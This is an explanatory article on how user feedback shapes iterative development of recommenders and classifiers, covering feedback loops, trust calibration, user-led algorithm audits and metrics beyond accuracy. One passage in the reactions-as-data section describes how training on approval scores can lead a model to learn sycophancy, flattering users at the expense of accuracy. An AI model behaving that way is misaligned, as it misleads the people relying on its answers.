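# User feedback in iterative model development: finding limitations, retraining, and the difference between trust and correctness

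## What does it mean to develop a model together with its users?

Many AI systems recommend things, such as an article to read, a film to watch or a case to examine, and a person decides what to do with the recommendation. Developing such a system together with its users means showing them its outputs, collecting their reactions and corrections, and training the next version partly on this feedback. The users here are end users, who use the outputs for their own purposes, unlike developers or annotators paid to label examples. This process is a feedback loop because the outputs of one version shape the training data of the next.

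The most familiar systems of this kind are recommenders, which select or rank options for a person. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, describe the usual design of a large one. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, a further model gives every candidate a score, and a last pass reorders the list, for instance so that one source does not fill it. In a simple version the score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

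score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(share)

People choose the weights applied to the predictions that the model learns from data. Suppose the model gives one article a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a share, and another a 10% chance of a click and a 6% chance of a share. If clicks and shares both have a weight of 1, the first article scores higher, 0.31 to 0.16. If the developers decide that a share counts five times as much as a click, the second scores higher, 0.40 to 0.35.

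### A news feed and a claims tool

In a news feed, the reader's taste is largely the standard. If someone would rather read about cricket than about the budget, a feed that offers cricket has done its job, and nobody can look up whether the reader was right. (Only largely, because an article can still be false, and readers sometimes regret what they clicked on.)

In *User Trust and Engagement*, a chapter of the software consultancy Equal Experts' handbook, a product owner recounts building a tool that recommends which repayment claims to investigate for fraud. Caseworkers were already investigating claims by hand. The data scientists, working apart from them, built a model that scored each claim from 0 to 100 for the overall likelihood of fraud. Hardly anyone used it, because the caseworkers could not tell where the number came from and still had to do the whole investigation. A second version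 scored the bank account involved in the repayment and listed the values behind the score. That gave caseworkers a place to start, and they used it much more. The chapter gives no accuracy figures for either version. The second version also differed in what it scored, what it showed, where staff saw it and how early they had a say, so we can't tell which change increased its use.

British government departments run tools of this kind. According to Tax Adviser's *AI in tax administration*, the tax authority uses AI to assess risk when taxpayers apply for repayments. The Department for Work and Pensions has used a model since 2021–22 on requests for advances of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* explains that the model's developers trained it on past claims and fraud referrals, and that a caseworker reviews whatever it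 flags. A diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the outcome of the review going back into the algorithm.

A claim is either fraudulent or not, so the tool's advice is either right or wrong. But nobody knows which until someone has finished investigating, and a claim that nobody opens may never be settled. Even an investigation ends in a human decision, and an official's rejection of a claim is evidence of fraud but doesn't prove it. According to official figures in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the benefits model directly saved under £5 million in three years, from around 7,000 high-risk requests that staff rejected.

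### Once round the cycle

Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) point out in *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm* that a recommender's interface both presents the model's predictions and carries the user's reactions back to the learning algorithm.

1. The current model shows its outputs: forty articles to a reader, or a morning's list of suspicious accounts to a caseworker.
2. The system logs the reactions. The reader opens three articles and hides one. The caseworker investigates some claims, skips others and marks one score as plainly wrong.
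3. Developers turn the log into training examples, each of which pairs what the model had to go on with what happened next. They have to make judgement calls, such as whether an article that the reader scrolled past was unwanted or just unseen.
4. They retrain the model on the new examples, often mixed with older ones.
5. They test the new version offline, on logged data that they kept out of the training. Would it have put the claims that turned out to be fraudulent nearer the top of the list? Such tests are cheap and expose nobody to a bad model, but the log holds reactions only to what the old version chose to show.
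6. They run an A/B test, a live experiment in which randomly chosen users get different versions of the system. Because chance decides who gets which, developers can put a large enough difference between the groups down to the model.
7. If the results are good, they release the new version to more and more users and watch for faults.
8. The new version's outputs then start the next turn.

The A/B test does not always settle whether to keep a change. Stray and colleagues describe a team that wants a news recommender to show a wider range of political views. In the test, variety may go up while clicks go down, and people inside the company then have to negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss. If they keep the change, they may add a guardrail, a numerical limit on how far later changes may reduce variety again. (This description draws on the contributors' own experience, since companies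 publish little about this process.) A short test can also miss slow effects. To detect these, *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends holdout groups, made up of users whom the platform exempts from design changes for twelve months or more.

The length of a turn varies widely. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, needs 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version of its code-suggestion model in front of users and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports a new version of the company's coding assistant every five hours. A claims tool could not learn from investigations that quickly, however well it was engineered, because the investigations would not have finished. It could learn that quickly from caseworkers' clicks, so its developers will always be tempted to use them.

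Users used to have a smaller part in model development. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), which argued for studying users as closely as algorithms, describes machine-learning specialists who sorted protein structures into groups for a team of biochemists. After each attempt, the two teams met. The biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together, or that a group was too small, and the specialists adjusted the settings and recomputed all the groupings. The specialists found this so laborious that they later wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting.

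Amershi and colleagues call the faster arrangement interactive machine learning, and trace the term in their field to a 2003 paper by Fails and Olsen. That paper's system, Crayons, let users with no training in machine learning mark foreground and background by painting strokes on an image. They immediately saw how the program divided up the rest, and painted more where it was wrong. Each update is immediate, small, and limited to one aspect of the model, so people can steer it by trial and error. Recommender systems are the best-known application. When a listener marks a song as disliked, the next suggestions change.

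### Reactions as data

Feedback is explicit when a user deliberately gives a judgement. Google PAIR's design guide *Let users give feedback* lists the common forms: a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, hiding an unwanted recommendation, flagging a harmful one, or filling in a report. Feedback is implicit when developers read a user's behaviour as a judgement, such as a click, a return visit or the time someone spends on a page.

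Explicit feedback takes effort, so only a small share of users give it, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) warns that this skews the data towards more expressive users. Implicit feedback is plentiful, but developers typically treat it as a sign of liking, which leaves them with little evidence of dislike. Some users now deliberately change what they click on or linger over to steer their feed, which blurs the boundary between the two kinds of feedback. Even deliberate feedback can be ambiguous, since a long comment under an article may express delight or fury. In experiments that Amershi and colleagues review, people who trained a software agent with rewards and penalties gave far more rewards than penalties, and people who taught a robot grew annoyed when it kept asking them questions.

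Unlike the feed, the claims tool can draw on the results of investigations. These results are about the claim itself, regardless of what the caseworker thought of the score.

Whichever signals developers choose, they nearly always optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. Reading time, for example, is a proxy for interest. Stray and colleagues point out that if older users read more slowly, a system that relies on reading time will overestimate their satisfaction. When Cursor retrained its code-suggestion model on users' reactions, the new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Acceptance is a good proxy for useful code only to the extent that programmers notice bad code before accepting it.

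A chat assistant can be studied in the same way, because users react to its answers by giving a thumbs-down, rephrasing the question or leaving. Some answers can be checked, like the claims tool's advice, and others are matters of taste, like what the feed shows.

Developers cannot ask people about every output a model produces in training, so they often build a reward model. They collect people's judgements on a sample of outputs, train one model to predict those judgements, and use its score to train another model. Recommendation platforms do something similar when they ask a small fraction of users survey questions, such as whether a post was worth their time, and predict from the replies how others would answer. In both cases the score is a prediction of approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a model trained on the score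 can learn sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

"The staff trust the tool" can mean that they say so, that they follow its advice, or that they would be right to follow it. Researchers on automation have had to distinguish these meanings. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, "will help achieve an individual’s goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. It treats reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic control and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on.

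Perceived trust is how far users say or show that they trust a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Trustworthiness is how far the system in fact performs as its users need. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both do damage. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted its navigation system and did not step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust led some paper-mill operators to reject automatic controllers that could have helped them. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

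Two studies of "trust" can measure different things because researchers define the word differently. *Trust Us* compares the two definitions that researchers on trust in AI cite most. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable. The paper reconciles the two by proposing that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive.

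Imagine one caseworker who uses the bank-account score every day.

- Fraudsters start to open a fresh account for each claim, and the score catches fewer of them. The results of the latest investigations are not in yet, so the caseworker thinks as well of the score as before and follows it as often. Only trustworthiness has changed.
- A colleague tells her about an honest claimant who waited weeks for money because of a high score. She now has doubts, but office rules oblige her to open every claim above a threshold, and she does. The model is the same and so is her reliance on it. Only her trust has changed.
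- A backlog builds up. The score sits in a separate dashboard, she has no time to open it, and she takes claims in order of date. Her opinion of the score is what it was, and so is its accuracy. Only reliance has changed.

According to the product owner, caseworkers ignored the real tool's first score and relied on the second. This doesn't show whether the second score was any better at finding fraud.

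### Two reasons for asking users

Developers involve users partly to find faults. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) observe in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* that people who regularly work with a system learn where it fails. These users may also be the first to notice when conditions no longer match the system's training data, and their reports can reveal errors that offline tests did not cover.

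Developers also want users to accept the model, because a correct fraud score catches no fraud if nobody looks at it. Equal Experts' *The importance of user involvement in MLOps* (2022), a short guide to running machine-learning models in live services, says that involving users will "secure buy-in from business users". The same consultancy's handbook recommends a feedback button next to each result, both to collect labelled data and to give users trust and a sense of power.

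Improving the model and winning users' acceptance can conflict. People who correct errors spend their time looking at them, and in an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues on a task with right answers, people who made corrections trusted the system less than people who did not. Conversely, Stray and colleagues cite evidence that placebo controls, settings that do nothing, can make users more satisfied, so a team that wanted only acceptance could get some of it without fixing anything. A team that asks caseworkers to mark every bad score might end up with a better model and more sceptical staff, and it would think it had failed if it measured success by acceptance.

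## Which limitations do users uncover, and how does a report become a correction?

An offline test measures a model only on the past cases that developers collected. If the test set contains no photographs of mosques, a model that calls every mosque a church won't score any lower for that error. Users run into the cases that the developers left out, and they often know things about them that nobody on the development team knows.

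### What users know that a test set lacks

Users find some limitations through local knowledge. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts the case of a product team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system. Once the system was live, the team learned that it labelled mosques, synagogues and other religious buildings as churches. In another case, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" in phrases directed at people of certain countries, such as Lebanon. Such an error would barely change an average score for translation quality, but anyone who reads both languages can see how bad it is.

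Users also notice when a system fails people like them. The facial-analysis software that researcher Joy Buolamwini needed for an engineering project did not recognise her face unless she wore a white mask. In the Gender Shades project, she then measured how accurately several commercial products classified faces of different genders and skin tones. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure. If a group makes up 5% of a test set, and the model fails on half of that group but makes no other errors, its accuracy is still 97.5%.

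Conditions also change after developers assemble a test set. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, where people began talking to it in ways its developers had not foreseen. In less than 24 hours it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft had to shut it down. The developers could not have tested Tay on those conversations because they had not happened yet.

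A test set also cannot show whether anyone can use a correct output. In Equal Experts' account, caseworkers seldom used the overall fraud score, which would have left them with the same investigation to do even if it had always been right. According to the product owner, the data scientists had thought the problem was how to tell staff which claims were fraudulent. The team developed the later bank-account score with the caseworkers, who found the values displayed beside it just as useful as the score.

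### Audits that users start themselves

Researchers and companies deliberately audit algorithms by feeding them many inputs and working out from the outputs how they behave. Shen and colleagues study users who do this in the course of using a product, which they call everyday algorithm auditing. They collected 15 cases, starting with well-known ones and searching news sites and social media for more. They covered products including search engines, translation and a credit card, and examined four cases closely.

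The best-known case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call with a Black colleague. Twitter's cropping algorithm, which chose the part of a picture to show in the preview, cut the colleague out. The user swapped the two faces left to right and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, so users swapped it with Obama's blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell. Users also tried different backgrounds, contrasts, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter had said that it tested the service for bias before using it. It then promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give users more control.

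Swapping the ties is a good test because it changes only one thing. But it can't show how often the algorithm selects lighter faces over darker ones, because users chose which pictures to try and were more likely to share striking results. To measure that rate, a developer has to run the algorithm on a sample of pictures that nobody chose for their results.

Publicity was a poor guide to whether a fault was real. Business owners spent years arguing that the review site Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They attracted wide attention, but they never proved the bias and their lawsuits failed. Guests on Booking.com found that a hotel given the lowest mark on every question still scored 2.5 out of 10. A researcher confirmed this with a formal audit, but few people heard about it. The company later lowered the minimum to 1, which Shen and colleagues think was probably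 an indirect result. On Twitter, a user pointed out in January 2019 that the same cropping algorithm had cut off the heads of both women in a picture and of neither man. Hardly anyone took this up and nothing changed, although this user had about as many followers as the one who started the 2020 audit. Shen and colleagues leave open why the earlier report drew so little attention.

Some audits like these have led major technology companies to change their algorithms or stop using them, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). But we can't use the 15 cases to estimate what share of faults users catch or how often their suspicions are wrong, because the cases came from a search of news and social media, which finds the complaints that spread.

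Going beyond anecdotes to a claim about a whole system can also require users to label thousands of outputs. *End-User Audits* (Lam et al., 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work. The user rates a small number of outputs. The tool compares these ratings with the individual ratings in the model's training data and predicts how the user would rate the rest of the test set, much as a film recommender uses the ratings of people with similar taste. It then shows the topics where the predicted ratings differ most from the model's outputs, lists likely errors, and guides the user in writing a report.

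Seventeen people without technical training used it to audit Perspective API, a widely used model that rates how toxic a comment is. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and some less reported ones, such as the model's tendency to miss veiled hate. Lam told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the aim was to see whether non-technical people could make claims about a whole system that would convince its developers.

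Toxicity has no agreed correct label, however, so a "likely error" here is a comment that this user would probably label differently from the model. Another user might agree with the model. Such a report can show that the model serves certain people badly, but the developers still have to decide whether to change it for everyone. The predictions may also be poor for users who resemble none of the original raters, and those users may have the most to report.

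More recent projects build the tools around a particular community. In *Whose Knowledge Counts* (2026), researchers who designed auditing tools with educators in Hawai‘i argue that practitioners rely too much on crowdwork platforms, where people do small tasks for pay, and that these platforms may not give the most productive results. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that gathers a community's ordinary conversations with language models, along with what people were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. Other tools serve individuals, such as the one in *Why am I seeing this* (2024), which lets web users test how their personal attributes relate to what a site recommends.

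### How much a piece of feedback tells the developer

An audit report is the most informative feedback a user can send, and most feedback is much less detailed. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with a high fraud score on a claim. She could respond in several ways, listed here from least to most informative.

- **A reaction.** She clicks a thumbs-down. The developer learns that something displeased her, which may have been the score, the layout or the number of claims still in her queue.
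- **A corrected label.** She marks the claim as honest. If she is right, the developer has the correct answer for this one claim and can train on it, but doesn't know why the model went wrong.
- **A corrected explanation.** The tool gives "new bank account" as the main reason for the score, and she marks that reason as a bad one. This tells the developer which part of the model's reasoning to change, and the change will affect other claims.
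- **A described pattern of failure.** She writes that the score has been wrong about customers of one bank ever since it merged with another and issued new account numbers. This covers claims that she has never seen, including future ones.

More informative feedback is more dangerous to accept unchecked, because a mistaken theory about bank mergers could spoil hundreds of training examples, compared with one for a mistaken label.

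### Correcting an explanation

The explanation of a simple model is fairly easy to correct. If the model adds up points for each word in a document, and a user says that a word should count for less, the developer lowers that word's points. But many recommenders and classifiers are opaque, which means nobody can follow their calculations. A neural network may represent a paper as a long list of numbers, none of which stands for a word, so the developer has no setting to change in response to the user's advice.

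Lee, Downey and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem in *LIMEADE* by translating the advice into training examples. They built their method into Semantic Sanity, a public recommender of computer-science papers.

1. The opaque model recommends a paper. A second, simple model, which approximates the opaque one, supplies the explanation. Its score for a paper is w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x measures how prominent a term is in the paper and each w is the weight of that term. If "agents" has a prominence of 0.3 and a weight of 2, it adds 0.6 to the score. The system displays four terms that contribute a lot.
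2. The user gives one of the terms a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
3. The system finds the 100 papers in which that term is most prominent and averages their lists of numbers. The average is a pseudo-example, an artificial paper described in the opaque model's own vocabulary. The system labels it as liked or disliked, according to the thumb.
4. It adds the pseudo-example to the papers that the user has already rated, and retrains the opaque model.

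The general method can also create many pseudo-examples and give more weight to those that resemble the item the user was looking at, because the user's advice may apply only to similar items. For example, a thumbs-up for "BERT" on a language-processing paper refers to a language model, but in biology the same word refers to a gene.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task with right answers. They trained twenty image classifiers, each to recognise one kind of object, such as a giraffe or a fire hydrant. Here the advice concerns regions of a picture. If a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder because of the helmet, the advice might be that the skis are evidence against a skateboard. The system then finds other pictures with similar regions and adds them to the training data as negative examples. The researchers simulated the advice, partly from existing outlines of the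 objects in the pictures, and no people took part.

Each classifier started with one positive and one negative example and was right 66.8% of the time on average. Adding one more labelled picture of each kind raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, and advice on the explanations of the same two pictures raised it by 9.3. Advice did better for 16 of the 20 objects, but the difference was statistically significant for only seven of those. In a repeat of the experiment with ten starting examples, labels added 0.9 points and advice added 0.6. Advice seems to help most when a model has seen so few examples that it has learned a coincidence, such as that every cat so far was black. The advice was simulated, so real users' mistakes could make the results worse.

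The second test measured users' preferences. Twenty-one people with experience reading computer-science papers each chose a topic and built two feeds on it, one by rating only papers and one by rating both papers and terms. They had up to ten minutes for each feed, and about half started with each method. They then compared the two.

| Which system … | Ratings of papers and terms | Ratings of papers only |
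|---|---|---|
| did you trust more? | 17 | 4 |
| gave you more control? | 21 | 0 |
| was more transparent? | 18 | 3 |
| made you more confident that you weren't missing relevant papers? | 18 | 3 |
| was more intuitive? | 9 | 12 |

Participants then rated new recommendations from both feeds without knowing which feed they came from. The differences were small, slightly favoured the version without term ratings, and were not statistically significant. So people strongly preferred a system whose papers they did not rate higher in the blind test. With only 21 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction. It also doesn't show what produced the trust, because the simpler version lacked explanations as well as term ratings. People who trusted the fuller version more had rated 5.4 more terms on average than those who trusted the simpler one. This suggests that giving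 advice played some part, but the comparison includes only four people who preferred the simpler version.

A further analysis by Lee and colleagues is more favourable to the method. It used logs from 30 feeds of people who used the site for their own purposes, and compared a ranker trained on rated papers with one that also had the users' term ratings, about four per feed. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, the term ratings raised the score from 0.884 to 0.899 with two rated papers and from 0.908 to 0.913 with ten. The gain was significant when all the training-set sizes they tried were taken together. But the ranker with term ratings had more information, so the analysis does not show whether users would have done as well by spending the same effort on rating a few more papers.

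The earlier experiments that Lee and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, users clearly improved a classifier by correcting its explanations. In others, people who could add or remove terms made their own search results or recommendations worse.

When a user of the recommender approved of "fairness", papers about fairness rose in the feed and their explanations listed "fairness" again, so the user soon had few new terms to react to. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing the displayed terms partly at random, which made the explanations a little less faithful to the model. Designers of such systems have to choose between the most accurate explanation and the one that leads users to give the most useful correction.

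### Whether understanding the system improves corrections

*Tell Me More* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people give a system better advice when they know how it will use it. In the study, 62 people used a music recommender over five days. They could rate songs, say why a song was wrong ("too mellow"), or set general rules, such as never to play anything from the 1980s. Everyone had a 15-minute introduction to the controls. About half, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the recommender worked, such as how it decides that two artists are similar. With that knowledge, a user could work out that a rare word like "Merseybeat" steers the system better than a common one like "oldies".

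The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions. Each answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by the person's confidence from 1 to 4, so totals could range from −24 to +24. The group that had the extra lesson scored higher both immediately afterward and five days later. People who used the recommender without the lesson showed no measurable gain in understanding how it worked.

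It is less clear that the lesson produced better playlists, since the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. People whose understanding scores improved most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the recommender had been worth the effort, but this improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. Its link with satisfaction was about as weak and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

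In the group with the extra lesson, those who improved most had also used the controls more. Kulesza and colleagues think that better understanding led to better adjustments, but people who experiment more may also learn more. They reply that the other group showed no such connection, but people who began without the basic idea may have learned less from experimenting. The study's only measure of playlist quality is what users said about it, which is hard to avoid when quality is a matter of taste.

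Over the five days, people without the extra lesson became more confident that they understood the recommender, going from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, but their actual understanding did not significantly improve. This is worrying for anyone who retrains on users' explanations, because they can't tell from a correction whether the user who sent it understood the system.

### From a described failure to new training data

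Developers can check a reported pattern of failure before acting on it. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) developed a procedure for this, modelled on software bug reports, in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*. One bug report may be enough to find a faulty line of code, but a learning system has no such line and a single wrong output may be a fluke, so developers need many reports of the same failure.

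The example model, which a passport office might use, decides whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses. It was over 99% accurate. The researchers showed paid crowdworkers photographs the model had misclassified, asked why it might have failed, and collected 163 short written reports. For a second model, which writes captions for pictures, they collected 55 reports and asked *how* the caption was wrong, since a caption can go wrong in many ways. Those reports showed that the model often mentioned a frisbee that wasn't there when it captioned pictures of standing dogs.

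Ten people with machine learning experience, eight of them doctoral students, then explored the glasses reports with a visual tool that places related words, such as "frames" and "rims", close together. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with glasses that had thin, clear or no rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected pictures where something covered the eyes.

Developers who suspect from user reports that a model fails on people with clear glasses frames could be wrong in two ways. The reports describe only failures, so the model may handle most people with clear frames correctly. Or something else may cause the failures, such as all the people in those photographs wearing their glasses low on the nose. The tool therefore lets developers search for more pictures of people with clear frames and see how often the model fails on them. They can also edit a photograph,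 for example by darkening the frames, and see whether the model's answer changes.

To test whether the reports led to a better model, the researchers retrained it with about 600 extra pictures from one of three sources: the original training data, a general web search for people with and without glasses, or a search for the weak spots that participants had named most often, such as clear frames and covered faces. They compared the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged pictures that do show glasses with the share of pictures with glasses that the model flags. The pictures of weak spots scored best at almost every training set size. Their advantage shrank as the original training set grew towards 70,000 pictures, because a few hundred new ones make little difference in a set that large.

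This is good evidence that descriptions of a model's failures can be used to improve it. It is weaker evidence about whether users would find those failures themselves. The researchers already had the right answers and showed the crowdworkers only mistakes, whereas in a live system someone has to notice the mistakes first.

### What users miss

Users can't report errors they can't recognise. The practitioners who tried the glasses tool thought that failure reports would suit pictures and captions, where anyone can see the mistake, but generally not financial data. Specialists can spot more errors, as a radiologist could in an x-ray. Daish, Micallef and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Co-Designing a Continuous-Learning Human-AI Interface*, plan to let police staff correct a model that detects online grooming, and point out that the usual arrangement depends on a person spotting the wrong predictions.

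A specialist still judges only what the system shows her. A caseworker who investigates high-scoring claims will find the false alarms, but she won't find fraud in the low-scoring claims that nobody opens. Similarly, eighteen participants in the paper-recommender study felt more confident that they weren't missing relevant papers when they used term ratings, but they couldn't see the papers they missed.

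A fault the user never notices may still harm other people. A caseworker can correct a fraud score in the tool, but an honest claimant waiting for her money cannot. Many successful audits depended on the user also being the person harmed. Latanya Sweeney, a professor who studies technology and government, happened to search Google for her own name and found advertisements linking it to an arrest record. If an employer had made the search, Sweeney would not have seen the advertisements, and the employer would have had no reason to complain. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of non-experts as auditors of public-sector AI, argues for involving citizens directly because they know what their communities need and consider fair. Developers would have to approach them, because people who don't use the tool can't use its feedback button.

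Users who send feedback are rarely a representative sample of all users. Recruiting crowdworkers doesn't clearly solve this. Cabrera and colleagues consider Amazon's crowdworkers a good approximation of American internet users, while Shen and colleagues object that these workers may not resemble a particular product's users and that they work outside the situations in which its faults appear. Both can be right, since a product for Persian speakers or benefit claimants does not serve the average internet user. User-led audits require even more of people. The Eticas Foundation, which has published its own guide to auditing, criticises them for shifting the work onto individuals who may lack the technical knowledge to build a case, and for creating a barrier for vulnerable communities.

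Explicit feedback is scarce, and its more informative forms can be even scarcer. On the public version of Semantic Sanity, users rated papers 21,713 times and terms 1,320 times, though they could rate terms only starting in the sixth month.

People who stop using a product send no feedback. Suppose that 1,000 people try a music service, and 300 give up in the first week because it has almost no songs in their language. The 700 who stay give it an average rating of 4.2 out of 5, and the 300 would have given it 1.5. The developers see 4.2, although the average for everyone who tried it would be about 3.4. If they retrain on the ratings they have, they will improve the service for the people it already suits. Office staff can also stop using a tool without leaving their jobs. Caseworkers seldom used the first fraud score, so a correction button beside it would have collected very little, and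 the developers could easily have mistaken the silence for satisfaction.

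## What do feedback loops optimise besides accuracy?

For a recommender, accuracy usually means predicting users' reactions well. Developers test this offline by comparing the model's predictions with ratings or clicks they kept out of the training data. For star ratings, the usual measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings.

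A low error doesn't guarantee a good recommendation. As Amatriain, Castells and colleagues point out, users receive lists of items, not predicted ratings. Suppose someone would give three films 5, 4 and 1 stars. One model predicts 4.4, 4.5 and 1, for an RMSE of 0.45. Another predicts 5, 4 and 2.5, for an RMSE of 0.87. The first model has about half the error, but it puts the wrong film at the top of the list. The second ranks all three films correctly and is wrong only about the rating of the last one.

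In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could cut its prediction error by 10%. The contest drew hundreds of researchers into the field and took nearly three years to produce a winner. Konstan and Terveen, in *Human-centered recommender systems*, credit it with real advances in machine learning but think the problem was largely irrelevant to users. The test included only films that the user had already watched. Predicting more accurately how much someone would hate a bad film counted as much as improving a prediction at the top of the list. The task also ignored context, such as whether someone had just finished a science-fiction trilogy at three in the morning.

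Konstan had made a more general version of this argument years earlier. McNee, Riedl and Konstan (2006), in *Being accurate is not enough*, wrote that the most accurate recommendations by the standard measures are sometimes not the most useful ones, and that the focus on accuracy had harmed the field. They described their arguments as informal. Riedl's favourite example was a supermarket recommender consisting of a printed sign that said "buy bananas and bread". These are among the most common purchases in American supermarkets, so the sign would have an excellent success rate, and it would help almost nobody. (Konstan and Terveen allow one exception: an obvious recommendation may convince a new user that the system understands them.)

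Some of the experiments that Konstan and Terveen review support the argument. In a 2005 study, people preferred more varied lists even though they rated the individual items lower. But in a later study, too much novelty made users less satisfied.

Whether accuracy is enough depends on what the user wants. *What Is Serendipity?* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants summaries of recent matches in a favourite football league, for whom accuracy is the right measure. Someone exploring unfamiliar music also needs the system to find things they would not have looked for. Surprising results don't help a caseworker looking for fraud if the claims are honest.

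### The other targets

Developers of recommenders commonly track several things besides accuracy.

| Target | A common measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Clicks, likes, replies, time spent | People also linger over things that annoy them |
| Surveyed satisfaction | Answers to a question such as whether a post was worth the user's time | Few people answer |
| Retention | Share of users who are still coming back after a week or a month | People may return from habit or for lack of an alternative |
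| Diversity | How much the items in a list differ from one another | The variety may come from items nobody wants |
| Novelty | Share of items that are new to the user | Some items are obscure because they are bad |
| User control | Whether users feel able to change what they get | A setting that does nothing can produce the same feeling |
| Perceived trust | Whether users say they trust the system, or follow its recommendations | Neither shows that the recommendations are right |

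Developers can calculate engagement, retention and diversity from their logs, but they have to ask users whether they feel in control. Pu, Chen and Hu's *A User-Centric Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems* presents a questionnaire for this called ResQue, with 32 questions covering 15 aspects of a user's experience, arranged in four layers. Users' perceptions of the system's qualities, such as the novelty of its recommendations, influence their beliefs about it, such as whether they are in control. Those beliefs influence their attitudes, which influence what they intend to do, such as buy an item or come back. *CRS-Que* extends the questionnaire to conversational recommenders, adding questions about how well the system understands the user and how human it seems.

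ResQue measures perceived accuracy, the degree to which users feel that recommendations match their interests, rather than accuracy against held-back data. Pu and colleagues defend this as easier to obtain and report that the two were strongly correlated in their earlier studies. That is plausible for films or shopping, where users know their own interests better than anyone, but it gives little reason to rely on perceived accuracy in a claims tool. A caseworker may feel that a score matches her idea of a suspicious claim even though that idea is wrong. Chen and Pu's evaluation framework is a better model for such tools because it combines measures of decision accuracy and effort with questions about trust.

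Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues (2012), in *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems*, studied how changing a system affects what users do. A better algorithm may not increase satisfaction if users don't notice the improvement, so their framework measures what users perceive separately from how they evaluate it. In four field trials and two controlled experiments, perceived quality or variety helped explain how changes to the system affected people's experience. The studies also linked reduced browsing to a more effective system, presumably because people found a good film sooner and stopped looking. A team that measured engagement by browsing time could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

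### Combining the targets into one score

A system that has to put items in order needs a single number for each item. The weighted sum of clicks and shares described earlier extends to any number of reactions:

score = Σₖ wₖ × P(k)

Here P(k) is the predicted probability of reaction k, wₖ is the weight developers give it, and Σₖ means summing over all reactions. Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

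Suppose a developer wants to rank two articles by clicks and by satisfaction, meaning a favourable answer to a survey question. Article A has a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.40 chance of satisfying the reader. Article B has a 0.20 chance of a click and a 0.70 chance of satisfying the reader. If clicks have a weight of 1 and satisfaction has a weight of w, then

A scores 0.30 + 0.40w
B scores 0.20 + 0.70w

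B overtakes A when 0.30w exceeds 0.10, which happens when w is above one third. For example, A leads by 0.38 to 0.34 when w is 0.2, and B leads by 0.90 to 0.70 when w is 1.

The predictions are the same in both cases, and more data would not determine the right value of w. An A/B test can measure how many clicks are lost when w is raised, but someone still has to decide whether the extra satisfaction justifies losing them. Developers could avoid setting w by hand, for example by choosing the value that brings the most users back the following month, but deciding that return visits are what matters is the same kind of value judgement.

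Diversity doesn't fit neatly into this formula, because it is a property of the whole list. A tenth article about the same football match adds no variety, however good it is, but it would add some to a list about cooking. This is one reason large recommenders reorder the list after scoring the items individually.

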